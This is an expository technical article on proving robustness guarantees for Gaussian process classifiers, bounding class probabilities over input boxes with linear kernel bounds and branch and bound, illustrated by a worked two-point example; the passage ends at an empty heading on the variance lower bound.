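# Certifying Gaussian process classifiers: bounding class probabilities over input regions by branch and bound

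## What a Gaussian process classifier computes, and what is to be certified

A Gaussian process classifier assigns each input a probability of belonging to a class. It holds a distribution over functions that could explain the training data and averages their predictions, so an input far from all the training data usually gets a probability near one half. This measure of uncertainty makes the model attractive where mistakes are serious, but a small change to an input can still change the predicted class. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) points out that accuracy on a test set does not show whether such inputs exist. Certifying a classifier means proving that some property, such as the probability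 of class 1 being above 0.54, holds at every input in a region, and the proof is called a certificate.

### The latent function and the link function

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel determine the distribution. The mean is usually zero before training. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, and so expresses an assumption about how quickly the function varies. Under the squared-exponential kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), every value has variance 1, and the covariance between values at two inputs is 0.61 when the inputs are one unit apart and 0.01 when they are three units apart. A training point therefore strongly influences predictions close to it and has almost no influence on predictions far from it.

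These function values can be any real number, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The classifier treats the random function as a latent function f and passes f(x) through a link function, an increasing function that maps the real line into the interval from 0 to 1. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) covers the two usual choices, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) and the probit Φ(f), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below f. Both equal one half at f = 0 and are nearly linear around it. The probit approaches 0 and 1 faster, so a badly misclassified training point lowers the likelihood more under it. Scaling the probit to Φ(λf), with λ > 0, makes the link steeper or flatter.

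With two classes, a single latent function is enough, because the probability of class 2 is one minus that of class 1. With more than two classes, the classifier needs one latent function per class.

### Why the posterior needs an approximation

Training uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior over the latent values f at the training inputs by the likelihood of the observed data, and then rescales the product. In regression with Gaussian noise, both factors are Gaussian in f, so their product is too. In classification, let yᵢ be +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2. Under the probit link, the label at xᵢ then has likelihood Φ(yᵢfᵢ), a smooth step that suppresses latent values of the wrong sign and leaves the others nearly unchanged. Multiplying a Gaussian by this step gives a skewed distribution, and with many labels the averages over it have no closed formula.

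Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, illustrate the effect with one latent value, a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and one observation of class 1. A numerical calculation puts the peak of the exact posterior at about 1.85 and its mean at about 3.91. The mean is higher because the step-shaped likelihood removes most of the prior below zero but keeps the long right tail. Only about 6% of the posterior probability lies below zero.

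Practical methods replace this lopsided distribution with a Gaussian. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, used the Laplace approximation. The log posterior has a single maximum under either link, and Newton's method finds it by repeatedly fitting a parabola to the log posterior at the current guess and moving to the top of the parabola. The Gaussian's mean is the location of this maximum, and its covariance comes from the curvature there. The approximation ignores the posterior's shape elsewhere. In the one-value illustration, Laplace's Gaussian has mean 1.85 and puts about 21% of its mass below zero, over three times the true share.

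Expectation propagation (EP) matches means and variances instead. It replaces each label's likelihood with a Gaussian factor of adjustable height, centre and width, then cycles through the labels until the factors converge. For each label, it replaces the Gaussian factor in the current approximation with the true likelihood, computes the mean and variance of the resulting one-dimensional distribution, and resets the factor so that the approximation has the same mean and variance. With a single label, EP recovers the mean of 3.91 and the correct variance exactly, but the Gaussian is symmetric, so it cannot reproduce the skew, and about 10% of its mass falls below zero. Kuss and Rasmussen had no proof that EP always converges, but they never saw it fail to converge with the probit link.

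The difference grows with the number of training points. The posterior then resembles a high-dimensional Gaussian restricted to the corner that agrees with the labels. Its peak stays near the origin while most of its mass lies far away, so Laplace's method systematically underestimates the size of the latent function and gives overly cautious probabilities. Nickisch and Rasmussen compared several approximations with long sampling runs and concluded that EP is almost always the best choice unless computing time is very tight. The choice of approximation also affects how robust the trained classifier is.

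Either method produces a Gaussian, from which the classifier makes its predictions. A certificate therefore bounds the probabilities given by the approximate model, not those that exact Bayesian inference would have given.

### The predictive formulas

Let x₁, …, x_N be the training inputs, K the N × N matrix of kernel values between them, and r(x) the vector of kernel values k(x, x₁), …, k(x, x_N) between a new input x and the training inputs. Let m be the mean of the approximate posterior at the training inputs, and let W be a diagonal matrix whose entries measure how sharply each label constrains its latent value. Under Laplace's method these entries are the curvatures of the negative log likelihood at the peak; under EP they come from the widths of the Gaussian factors. The latent value at x is then Gaussian, with latent mean and latent variance

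μ(x) = t₁k(x, x₁) + … + t_N k(x, x_N), where t = K⁻¹m,

Σ(x) = k(x, x) − r(x)ᵀ S r(x), where S = (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹.

The formulas for regression have the same form, with the noise variance in place of W⁻¹, so a class label acts roughly like a noisy measurement of the latent function. The vector t and the matrix S are fixed once training ends. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, note that Laplace, EP and various sparse approximations that need less computation all fit these two equations, each with its own t and S. A bounding method that starts from the equations works for all of them.

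The class probability π(x) is the link function averaged over the latent Gaussian at x:

π(x) = ∫ σ(f) N(f | μ(x), Σ(x)) df,

where σ is the link function and N(f | μ, Σ) the Gaussian density with mean μ and variance Σ. For the logistic link the integral has no closed form. For the probit it does:

π(x) = Φ( μ(x) / √(λ⁻² + Σ(x)) ).

The formula follows from reading Φ(λf) as the probability that independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance λ⁻² falls below f. Averaging over f gives the probability that f minus the noise is positive. This difference is Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ + λ⁻², and the formula is the probability that it exceeds zero.

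A larger latent variance moves π towards one half but never past it. For both links, π therefore exceeds one half exactly when μ is positive, so with two classes the most probable class depends only on the latent mean. Whether π exceeds any other threshold, such as 0.54, also depends on the variance.

### A two-point example

The smallest useful classifier has one input dimension and two training points, x = −1 with class 2 and x = +1 with class 1. Suppose it uses the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the probit link with λ = 1, and the Laplace approximation.

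The two training inputs are two units apart, so K has ones on its diagonal and e⁻² ≈ 0.135 off it. By symmetry, the posterior peaks at latent values of the form (−a, a). Setting the gradient of the log posterior to zero gives a = (1 − e⁻²) φ(a)/Φ(a), where φ is the standard normal density, so a ≈ 0.459. Dividing by 1 − e⁻² gives t ≈ (−0.531, 0.531). The curvature at each label is about 0.525, so adding W⁻¹ to K increases each diagonal entry by 1.905. Inverting the sum gives S, with about 0.345 on the diagonal and −0.016 off it.

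The question to settle is whether the probability of class 1 stays above 0.54 for every input in T = [0.5, 2.5]. At the centre, x = 1.5, the kernel values to the two training points are 0.044 and 0.882. The latent mean is 0.531 × (0.882 − 0.044) ≈ 0.445, the latent variance is 1 − 0.268 = 0.732, and π = Φ(0.445/√1.732) ≈ 0.632. The same arithmetic at other inputs gives:

| Input x | Latent mean μ(x) | Latent variance Σ(x) | Class probability π(x) |
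|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.704 | 0.590 |
| 1.0 | 0.459 | 0.653 | 0.639 |
| 1.5 | 0.445 | 0.732 | 0.632 |
| 2.0 | 0.316 | 0.873 | 0.591 |
| 2.5 | 0.171 | 0.964 | 0.549 |

The probability falls to the left of the training point at +1 because the opposite label at −1 lowers the mean. It falls to the right because there are no more training points, so the mean returns toward 0 and the variance toward 1. At x = 3, just outside the region, π is 0.520. Averaging over the latent variance also lowers the probability. At x = 2.5 the classifier gives 0.549, while applying the link function to the mean alone would give 0.568.

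### The probability range

For a closed and bounded region T, the probability range is the interval from π_min(T) to π_max(T), where

π_min(T) = min π(x) over all x in T, and π_max(T) = max π(x) over all x in T.

Since π is continuous, it attains both π_min(T) and π_max(T) somewhere in T. These two values determine whether the probability stays above or below a given threshold throughout T. For example, it stays above 0.54 if and only if π_min(T) > 0.54. Similarly, π_min(T) > 0.5 if and only if no input in T is assigned to class 2. The probability stays below an upper limit if and only if π_max(T) is below that limit.

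Each row of the table tests one input, and such tests can refute the claim but cannot prove it. The value at x = 2.5 shows that π_min(T) is at most 0.549, and a single value at or below 0.54 would have refuted the claim. Any finite number of tests leaves infinitely many inputs unchecked. A finely drawn curve for this classifier rises to about 0.643 near x = 1.2 and is lowest at the right-hand end of T, so the claim looks true with a margin of about 0.009. A proof also needs a limit on how far π can drop between neighbouring test points, which is already a bound over an interval. Drawing the curve becomes impractical as the number of input coordinates grows. A grid with ten values per coordinate has 10¹¹ points for the eleven-feature spam classifier that Patanè and colleagues trained.

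Even a targeted search for misclassified inputs can miss them, so a failed search is weak evidence of safety when the classifier's function is strongly curved. Patanè and colleagues compared their bounds with an attack that follows the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. On a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, the gradient at the chosen test point led away from the boundary between the classes. The attack found no misclassified input however large the region was, although the bounds proved that larger regions contained one.

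Both Blaas and colleagues and Patanè and colleagues rule out solving the two optimisation problems exactly, because no general method can do this for non-linear global problems. The latent mean is already hard to minimise. It is a sum of bumps, one centred on each training point, and the weights t can have either sign, so positive and negative bumps overlap and can create many local minima. A local optimiser finds one of these minima but does not show that it is the lowest. Tang, Kudva and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization*, study this problem for regression, where the mean is the whole prediction. They report that solvers that use the true mean scale poorly with the number of training points, and that faster methods replace the kernel with a piecewise-linear approximation, so the minimum they find need not be the minimum of the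 original function. The class probability also depends on the latent variance, which is quadratic in the kernel values and appears inside a square root that divides the mean.

A certificate needs only a proved lower bound on π_min(T), not its exact value. In the example, any such bound above 0.54 is enough. If the first bound is too low, the region can be split into smaller pieces, on which the bounds are tighter. Enough splitting brings the proved lower bound and a tested upper bound to within any chosen tolerance ε of each other.

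The bounds come from work on regression. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) bounded the posterior mean and variance over a whole region by first bounding the kernel, then applying those bounds in the prediction formulas. They used this to limit the probability that a function drawn from the posterior changes by more than a set amount somewhere in the region. Their result relies on the output being Gaussian, which a class probability is not. Blaas and colleagues used bounds on the mean and variance to derive bounds on the class probability, which they put inside the branch-and-bound search just described. Their guarantee applies to the averaged probability itself and uses the full latent distribution, whereas an earlier guarantee for two-class models used only the latent mean. Patanè and colleagues, largely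 the same group, then extended the closed-form bounds from the probit to the logistic link and from the squared-exponential kernel to most common kernels, and also covered regression and sparse approximations. Few others have worked on the problem, and *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) still describes robustness guarantees for Gaussian processes as relatively underexplored.

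## Choosing the region, the threshold and the kind of guarantee

Before computing any bound, the user has to choose a region T and a property that should hold at every input in it. In the two-point example, the region was the interval from 0.5 to 2.5, and the property was that the probability of class 1 stays above 0.54. Small changes to these choices can change whether the property holds. If the interval ended at 2.7, the property would fail, because the probability there is 0.535.

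### The region

The usual region is a box around a test point x*, where each coordinate can change by at most γ in either direction. Coordinates on different scales need different widths. If a coordinate has natural limits, such as a pixel's range from black to white, the user can clip the box to those limits. The interval in the example is the box with x* = 1.5 and γ = 1. With the same centre, the probability stays above 0.54 while γ is below about 1.12, and the predicted class stays the same while γ is below 1.5.

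A box allows every combination of changes within its widths, including some that no attacker or faulty sensor could produce. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, argue that the choice of region should reflect what an attacker can do. A spammer may control only a few of the features that a spam filter uses, while stickers on a road sign alter only part of the image but may alter that part a lot.

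Setting some widths to zero fixes those coordinates but leaves the region a box, and the search takes less computation when fewer coordinates vary. Cardelli and colleagues used such regions on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They picked out salient patches with an image-processing method called SIFT. The region for each patch contained every image that differed from the original only in that patch's pixels, each by at most γ. For 14 patches from three images, they bounded the probability of a large drop in confidence. Raising γ from 0.05 to 0.15 almost doubled the bound for some patches and barely changed it for others. The ranking of patches by robustness also changed, so a ranking at one γ may not hold at another.

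Guarantees for separate groups of coordinates do not combine into a guarantee for changing the groups together. Suppose changes to either of two groups can lower the probability from 0.62 to 0.55. If the effects add, changing both groups lowers it to 0.48 and the predicted class changes. To cover an attacker who may change any two features of a 57-feature spam filter, the user needs a box for every pair, or 1,596 boxes. Covering any three features takes 29,260 boxes.

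Patanè and colleagues handle regions of other shapes by covering them with boxes, since a finite number of boxes can cover any closed and bounded set. The lowest of the lower bounds for the boxes is a lower bound on π_min(T), and the highest of the upper bounds is an upper bound on π_max(T).

Covering T with boxes loosens the bound, because the boxes also contain inputs outside T. Suppose T is a disc of radius 1 around x*, and the probability is 0.65 at the centre and falls linearly by 0.1 per unit in the direction of one diagonal of the enclosing square. The minimum is 0.55 over the disc but 0.509 over the square, whose corners are 1.41 units from the centre. A bound over the square therefore cannot prove that the probability stays above 0.54 on the disc. Squares of side 0.05 that overlap the disc extend at most 0.071 beyond it, so the minimum over them is at least 0.543, which is high enough.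 Covering the disc takes more than 1,200 of these squares, although larger ones can be used away from the edge.

The mismatch between a ball and the box around it grows with the number of coordinates d, since the box's corners are √d times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Covering the region T with smaller boxes can make the error as small as the user likes, but it takes more boxes. An input that lies in a box but outside T is not a counterexample to a claim about T, so any search for counterexamples has to stay inside T.

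### The threshold

A threshold other than one half makes sense when one kind of error is worse than the other. If wrongly predicting class 1 carries four times the loss of wrongly predicting class 2, predicting class 1 has the lower expected loss only when π exceeds 0.8. Patanè and colleagues point out that the same probability ranges also work for weighted losses like this one.

The threshold also has to suit the probabilities that the model produces. In the two-point example, no input has a probability of class 1 above about 0.643, so the claim that the probability stays below 0.7 is true everywhere and is not evidence of robustness. Smith and colleagues describe the same problem in heavily regularised models, where a penalty on large weights keeps the output so close to one half that no change to the input can move it to a fixed threshold. They instead set their thresholds at the 5th and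 95th percentiles of the model's latent mean at the training points.

When the threshold is close to the true extreme, the bounds must be tight. The margin in the example is about 0.009, so a search that stops at a tolerance of 0.02 may end with a proved lower bound of 0.53, which leaves the claim undecided. A tolerance of 0.005 is small enough to prove it.

### The property

Certifying that a class probability stays above or below a threshold requires bounding only its minimum or its maximum over the region, respectively. With two classes, one of these bounds is also enough to certify that the predicted class doesn't change. Certifying that the probability varies by at most δ requires both bounds.

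The limit δ can apply to the difference in π between x* and any other input in T, or between any two inputs in T. The table shows the conditions for the two-point classifier on [0.5, 2.5], with x* = 1.5 and π(x*) = 0.632.

| Property over T | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability stays above 0.54 | π_min(T) > 0.54 | Holds: the minimum is 0.549 |
| Probability stays below 0.64 | π_max(T) < 0.64 | Fails: the maximum is 0.643 |
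| Predicted class stays class 1 | π_min(T) > 0.5 | Holds |
| Probability stays within 0.09 of π(x*) | π(x*) − π_min(T) ≤ 0.09 and π_max(T) − π(x*) ≤ 0.09 | Holds: the differences are about 0.08 and 0.01 |
| Any two probabilities differ by at most 0.09 | π_max(T) − π_min(T) ≤ 0.09 | Fails: the difference is 0.094 |

The predicted class can stay the same over a region even where its probability is close to 0.5. This classifier predicts class 1 for every x > 0, so the class is the same throughout [0.5, 4], but the probability at x = 4 is only 0.502. The class can also change where the probability varies little. Over [−0.1, 0.1] the probability varies by less than 0.04, from 0.481 to 0.519, but the predicted class changes at zero.

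The names for these properties differ between papers. Blaas and colleagues use "safety" for an unchanged class and "δ-robustness" for limited variation around x*, while Patanè and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" for an unchanged class. Blaas and colleagues also measure variation over the whole list of class probabilities, with a norm the user chooses. With two classes, if one probability rises by 0.09, the other falls by 0.09, so the Euclidean norm of the change is 0.127.

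### More than two classes

With several classes, the predicted class c stays the same throughout T if its probability exceeds that of every other class at each input in T. Patanè and colleagues check this by comparing the smallest probability of c over T with the largest probability of each other class over T. If the smallest probability of c exceeds all of these maxima, the predicted class is c everywhere in T.

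This range test is sufficient but not necessary, because class c may have its lowest probability at one input and a rival its highest at another. Suppose T is a line segment, the predicted class is A, and the three class probabilities change steadily from one end to the other:

| Position in T | Class A | Class B | Class C | A minus its closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
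| Middle | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Right end | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The range test fails because the smallest probability of A, 0.40, is below the largest probability of B, 0.44. But moving to the right lowers the probability of C and raises those of A and B equally, so A stays 0.10 ahead of B everywhere.

Blaas and colleagues give the exact condition, which uses the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival at the same input:

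min over x in T of [π_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of π_j(x)] > 0.

In the example this minimum is 0.10, so the margin test succeeds. The margin test improves on the range test only if the method bounds the difference between the two probabilities as a single function. Subtracting a separate upper bound on B from a separate lower bound on A is equivalent to the range test.

Splitting the region is another solution. On the left half of the segment, A is at least 0.40 and B at most 0.37. On the right half, A is at least 0.47 and B at most 0.44. The range test succeeds on each half, so A is the predicted class throughout. The user has to compare the classes within each piece, because merging the pieces into one range per class for the whole of T before comparing would make the test fail again. With two classes, the two tests are equivalent, because one probability is lowest exactly where the other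 is highest. Both reduce to π_min(T) > 0.5 when class 1 is the prediction.

### Other formal guarantees

The properties so far concern the averaged class probability. Cardelli and colleagues instead put an upper bound on the probability that a single function f from the posterior falls by more than δ between x* and some other input in T. Checking inputs one at a time is not enough for this. In their illustration, ten independent values are each safe with probability 0.85, but the probability that all ten are safe is only about 0.20.

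The bound for the whole region is exp(−η²/(2ξ)), where ξ is the largest variance of f(x*) − f(x) over T. The value of η is δ minus both the largest fall in the posterior mean from its value at x* and an upper limit on the expected size of the largest random deviation from that mean. If δ = 1, the mean falls by at most 0.2, the limit on the expected deviation is 0.3 and ξ = 0.04, then η = 0.5 and the bound is about 0.044. The theorem applies only when η is positive, so with the same mean and deviation values it gives no bound for δ of 0.5 or less.

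For the MNIST digits, Cardelli and colleagues fitted the class labels with regression, which kept the output Gaussian, as their result requires. On a two-dimensional regression problem, they compared the bound with an estimate from 10,000 sampled functions, each evaluated on a grid of 2,025 points. Sampling on a grid can only underestimate the probability. The bound was looser where the posterior variance was higher.

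The two kinds of guarantee can give completely different results. Suppose the posterior consists of straight lines through zero whose random slopes are equally likely to be positive or negative. The averaged class probability is then one half at every input, although nearly every individual line varies. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker can change the classifier's output needs the bound on the averaged probability. The bound on sampled functions is better for someone who is using the Gaussian process to learn about an unknown quantity, such as a physical response, and wants to know how likely that quantity is to change sharply near x*.

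Smith and colleagues give a guarantee for every starting input in a box-shaped domain, rather than for a single test point. For a two-class model, they find a minimum number of coordinates that an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. Computing π_min and π_max over the whole domain would not give this number, because the two extremes do not show how many coordinates separate confident inputs of opposite classes.

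The method first bounds how far a change to one coordinate can raise the latent mean, whatever the values of the other coordinates. Each bound holds from any starting input, so the bounds can be added to cover changes to several coordinates. An attacker needs at least as many changes as it takes for the largest bounds to add up to the gap between the two confidence thresholds. On a synthetic problem with eight coordinates, the gap was 0.321 and the largest bound for one coordinate was 0.220, so an attacker has to change at least two. A brute-force search found a single change that moved the mean by 0.144, so the bound was only moderately loose.

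Training points add bumps to the latent mean, and much of the looseness comes from adding up the largest rise from each bump even when the rises occur in different places. With four well-separated bumps of height 1 along a coordinate, the total is 4, while the true largest rise is about 1. Smith and colleagues tighten the bound by cutting the coordinate into slices and bounding each combination of starting and finishing slice separately. With three slices, the bound for a move from the first to the last falls below about 1.5.

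The results varied widely between datasets. One version of the classifier distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, using 475 pixels, with perfect test accuracy, and at least 76 pixels had to change to cause a confident mistake. For a spam filter with 57 features, the method could not rule out that changing one feature would be enough to cause such a mistake. The bound gets looser as the number of training points grows, so Smith and colleagues often replaced the training data with a small set of representative points, up to about 30. They developed the method mainly for the squared-exponential kernel and the Laplace approximation.

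Smith and colleagues also ignore the latent variance, arguing that it only moves predictions towards one half and so makes changes in the probability smaller. This argument holds when a prediction changes from confidence in one class to confidence in the other, since the latent mean must then move at least as far as it would without the variance, but not when the probability stays on the same side of one half. In the two-point example, moving from x = 1.0 to x = 1.5 lowers the averaged probability by 0.007, while applying the link function to the mean alone gives a fall of only 0.005. Their bound is the better choice against an attacker who can change a few coordinates by any amount, when the inputs to protect are not known in advance.

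Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, bound the probability that an attack succeeds. Their bound depends on the size of the change to the input, the kernel, and the distance between the closest two training points with different labels. In the two-point example, that distance is 2, between the points at −1 and +1. Like Cardelli and colleagues on MNIST, they fit the labels with regression, which keeps the output Gaussian. They also need an assumption about proximity that users have to check for their data. The bound requires no search over a region, so it suits a quick comparison of kernels or datasets. But an attack can still succeed when its probability of success is small, so a user who has to rule out every harmful change near a particular input needs the probability range.

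## Bounding the latent mean and variance over a box

The class probability depends on the input only through the latent mean μ(x) and the latent variance Σ(x), so the method first bounds these two functions. For a box T, it computes constants μ_L, μ_U, Σ_L and Σ_U such that μ_L ≤ μ(x) ≤ μ_U and Σ_L ≤ Σ(x) ≤ Σ_U for every x in T.

The simplest approach is to bound each kernel value by a constant. In the two-point example, μ(x) = 0.531 × [k(x, 1) − k(x, −1)]. For x in [0.5, 2.5], k(x, 1) is at least 0.325 and k(x, −1) is at most 0.325, so μ(x) is at least 0. The true minimum is 0.171. The bound is loose because it combines kernel values from two different inputs: k(x, 1) is lowest at x = 2.5, while k(x, −1) is highest at x = 0.5.

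Cardelli and colleagues reduced this loss by bounding each kernel value with a simple function of x instead of a constant. They summed these functions before minimising, so that every term is evaluated at the same x. This gave bounds on the mean and an upper bound on the variance. Blaas and colleagues added the lower bound on the variance. The general derivation below follows Patanè and colleagues.

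### Separating distance from shape

A kernel value k(x, x_i) is a curved function of all d coordinates of x. Patanè and colleagues write it as

k(x, x_i) = ψ(φ(x, x_i)),

where φ is a sum with one term per coordinate and ψ is a function of a single number. (This φ has nothing to do with the normal density in the earlier calculations.) For the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance v and a weight θ_j on each coordinate,

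φ(x, x_i) = θ₁(x₁ − x_i1)² + … + θ_d(x_d − x_id)², and ψ(φ) = v e^(−φ).

Here φ is a weighted squared distance, and ψ turns it into a covariance. The two-point example has v = 1 and θ = 1/2. The function to approximate, ψ, has one argument however many coordinates there are.

In each coordinate of a box, the squared difference from x_i is largest at the end of the interval farther from x_i. It is smallest at the nearer end, or zero if x_i lies inside the interval. The coordinates vary independently, so adding these values gives the exact range of φ over the box. In the example, inputs in [0.5, 2.5] are between 1.5 and 3.5 units from the training point at −1, so φ runs from 1.125 to 6.125. They are between 0 and 1.5 units from the training point at +1, so φ runs from 0 to 1.125.

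The derivation places three conditions on the kernel:

- φ is a sum of one term per coordinate, and each term has a continuous derivative.
- ψ has a continuous derivative and finitely many inflection points, where it changes between curving upwards and curving downwards.
- There is a function U that gives an upper bound on any weighted sum c₁φ(x, x₁) + … + c_Nφ(x, x_N) over the box, where the weights c_i can have either sign.

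### Replacing the curve with straight lines

The next step is to bound ψ below and above by straight lines in φ over the range that φ takes in the box. If ψ is convex (curves upwards) over this range, any tangent lies below it and the chord joining its end points lies above it. If ψ is concave (curves downwards), the tangent gives the upper line and the chord the lower one.

Patanè and colleagues draw the tangent at the midpoint m of the range from p to q. The tangent is ψ(m) + ψ′(m)(φ − m), which has slope ψ′(m) and intercept ψ(m) − mψ′(m). The chord over the range has slope [ψ(q) − ψ(p)]/(q − p) and passes through (p, ψ(p)).

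The function e^(−φ) is convex everywhere, so the squared-exponential kernel needs only these two constructions. This convexity depends on using the squared distance. As a function of ordinary distance, the same kernel is a bell curve, which is concave near its peak and convex in its tails.

In the example, the range of φ for the training point at +1 has its midpoint at 0.5625, where e^(−φ) is 0.570. The tangent there has slope −0.570, so the lower line is 0.890 − 0.570φ. For the training point at −1, the chord joins the kernel values 0.325 and 0.002, so the upper line is 0.397 − 0.0645φ.

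When ψ has an inflection point inside the range, Patanè and colleagues cut the range there and find a line for each piece. Suppose they want a lower line and ψ is concave on the left piece and convex on the right. The left line is a chord and the right line is a tangent. At the cut, the chord meets the curve and the tangent is on or below it. They extend the tangent over the whole range. If it is also at or below the chord at the far left, it is at or below the chord on the entire left piece, so it bounds the whole curve. Otherwise, they use the line from the left end of the chord to the right end of the tangent.

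The cosine, which appears in some of the kernels described later, needs this construction. On the range from 0 to 2, it is concave from 0 to π/2 and convex from π/2 to 2. The tangent at the midpoint of the convex piece equals −0.423 at φ = 2 and 1.53 at φ = 0, where it exceeds the cosine's value of 1. Lowering the left end to 1 while keeping the right end fixed gives the line 1 − 0.711φ, which stays below the cosine over the range.

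If there are several inflection points, the procedure merges the two leftmost pieces, then the result with the next piece, and so on. If the left line is lower at a cut, the same rule applies with left and right exchanged. Applying the procedure to −ψ gives the upper line.

If the range of φ has width w and the second derivative of ψ is at most M in absolute value, the chord and the midpoint tangent are each within Mw²/8 of the curve. Halving w therefore divides this limit by four, while the error of a constant bound only about halves.

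### Adding the lines to bound the mean

The latent mean is t₁k(x, x₁) + … + t_N k(x, x_N). A lower bound on this sum needs a lower bound on each term. Where t_i is positive, the lower line for the kernel value gives one. Where t_i is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so the term is smallest when the kernel value is largest, and the upper line is the one to use. Multiplying the chosen line by t_i gives an intercept a_i and a slope b_i such that

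t_i k(x, x_i) ≥ a_i + b_i φ(x, x_i) for every x in T.

Adding these inequalities over the training points gives

μ(x) ≥ a₁ + … + a_N + b₁φ(x, x₁) + … + b_Nφ(x, x_N).

The right-hand side still depends on x, but it is much easier to minimise than the mean. For the squared-exponential kernel, expanding the squares and collecting the terms for each coordinate leaves one parabola per coordinate:

θ_j (B x_j² − 2C_j x_j + D_j),

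where B is the sum of the b_i, C_j is the sum of the b_i x_ij, and D_j is the sum of the b_i x_ij². Since no term involves two coordinates at once, the minimum over the box is the sum of the separate minima over the intervals. If B is positive, each parabola opens upwards and has its lowest point at x_j = C_j/B. The minimum is there if that point lies in the interval, and at the nearer end if it does not. If B is zero or negative, the minimum is at one of the ends.

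In the example, the training point at +1 has a positive weight and contributes 0.531 × (0.890 − 0.570φ). The training point at −1 has a negative weight and contributes −0.531 × (0.397 − 0.0645φ). Substituting φ = (x − 1)²/2 and φ = (x + 1)²/2 and adding gives

μ(x) ≥ −0.1341x² + 0.3365x + 0.1276.

This parabola opens downwards, so its minimum over [0.5, 2.5] is at an endpoint. Its value is 0.262 at x = 0.5 and 0.131 at x = 2.5, so μ_L = 0.131. The straight lines close about three quarters of the gap between the constant bound of 0.000 and the true minimum of 0.171.

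The upper bound comes from exchanging the two kinds of line, or equivalently from finding a lower bound on −μ. In the example, the resulting parabola peaks inside the interval, at x = 1.09, and gives μ_U = 0.495. The true maximum is 0.473, and constant bounds on the kernel values give 0.529.

For other kernels, the terms in x may not form parabolas, and this is where the function U comes in. U bounds a weighted sum of the φ values from above, while the lower bound on the mean needs the sum bounded from below. Minimising a sum is the same as maximising its negative and changing the sign of the answer, so

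μ_L = a₁ + … + a_N − U(−b₁, …, −b_N).

The signs need care in an implementation because the 2021 preprint by Patanè and colleagues prints the last term as U(b₁, …, b_N), without the two minus signs. In the example, that version gives 0.339, almost twice the true minimum, so it is not a lower bound. The proof in the 2022 journal version has the correct signs. The statement of the result also omits the factor t_i, although a lemma in the appendix includes it.

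For the squared-exponential kernel, the minimisation over x is exact, so the only error comes from replacing the curve with lines. In the example, the chord for the training point at −1 meets the curve at x = 2.5, so the whole gap of 0.040 comes from the tangent for the training point at +1. That tangent touches the curve at φ = 0.5625, but the minimum is at φ = 1.125. Drawing the tangent at φ = 1.125 instead gives the true minimum, μ_L = 0.171.

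Every tangent to a convex function lies on or below the function, so a user can try several tangents and keep the highest resulting lower bound. Tang and colleagues warn that a single tangent at the midpoint can loosen the bound. Their newer method approximates each kernel term with several line segments.

### The upper bound on the variance

For a kernel whose value at zero distance is the constant v, the latent variance is

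Σ(x) = v − r(x)ᵀ S r(x),

where r(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training points. The quadratic term is the amount by which the training data reduce the prior variance. The variance is largest where this reduction is smallest, so an upper bound on the variance requires a lower bound on rᵀSr.

The quadratic rᵀSr is convex in r, with its minimum at r = 0, because S is the inverse of the positive definite matrix K + W⁻¹. It is not convex in x, because each kernel value is a nonlinear function of x. As x moves through the box, r(x) traces out a curved surface in N-dimensional space, and minimising the quadratic over that surface is hard.

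Patanè and colleagues therefore treat r as a separate variable and replace the surface with a larger region that has flat sides. They minimise rᵀSr over x, r and the values of φ, under these constraints:

- Each x_j stays in its interval.
- Each coordinate's term φ_ij lies between two straight lines in x_j.
- φ_i is the sum of φ_i1, …, φ_id.
- r_i lies between the lower and upper lines in φ_i.

The lines in x_j come from the same chord and tangent constructions as before. In the example, the term for the training point at +1 is (x − 1)²/2, which lies between 0.5x − 0.625 and 0.5x − 0.125 on [0.5, 2.5]. For the training point at −1, (x + 1)²/2 lies between 2.5x − 0.625 and 2.5x − 0.125.

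All the constraints are linear and the objective is convex, so this is a convex quadratic programme. Any local minimum is also the global minimum, and standard software can find it. Every true pair of x and r(x) satisfies the constraints, but other pairs may too, so the programme's minimum can be lower than the true one but never higher. Subtracting it from v therefore gives a valid upper bound on the variance, Σ_U.

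Blaas and colleagues also restrict each r_i to its own range over the box, which tightens the variance bound considerably in the example. The kernel value for the training point at +1 is never below 0.325 in the box, but its tangent falls to 0.249 at x = 2.5. With only the sloping lines as constraints, the programme allows values this low and gives Σ_U = 0.979. Adding the range constraints lowers Σ_U to 0.964, which is within 0.0001 of the true maximum.

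Bounding the terms of the quadratic one by one gives 0.974. In the example, writing r₁ and r₂ for the kernel values to the training points at −1 and +1,

rᵀSr = 0.345r₁² + 0.345r₂² − 0.032r₁r₂.

The termwise bound uses the smallest values of r₁ and r₂ in the squares and their largest values in the product. The quadratic programme avoids this inconsistency because each variable must take the same value in every term.

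For kernels where k(x, x) varies with x, the user replaces v with the largest value of k(x, x) over the box when computing Σ_U, and with the smallest when computing Σ_L.

### The lower bound on the variance

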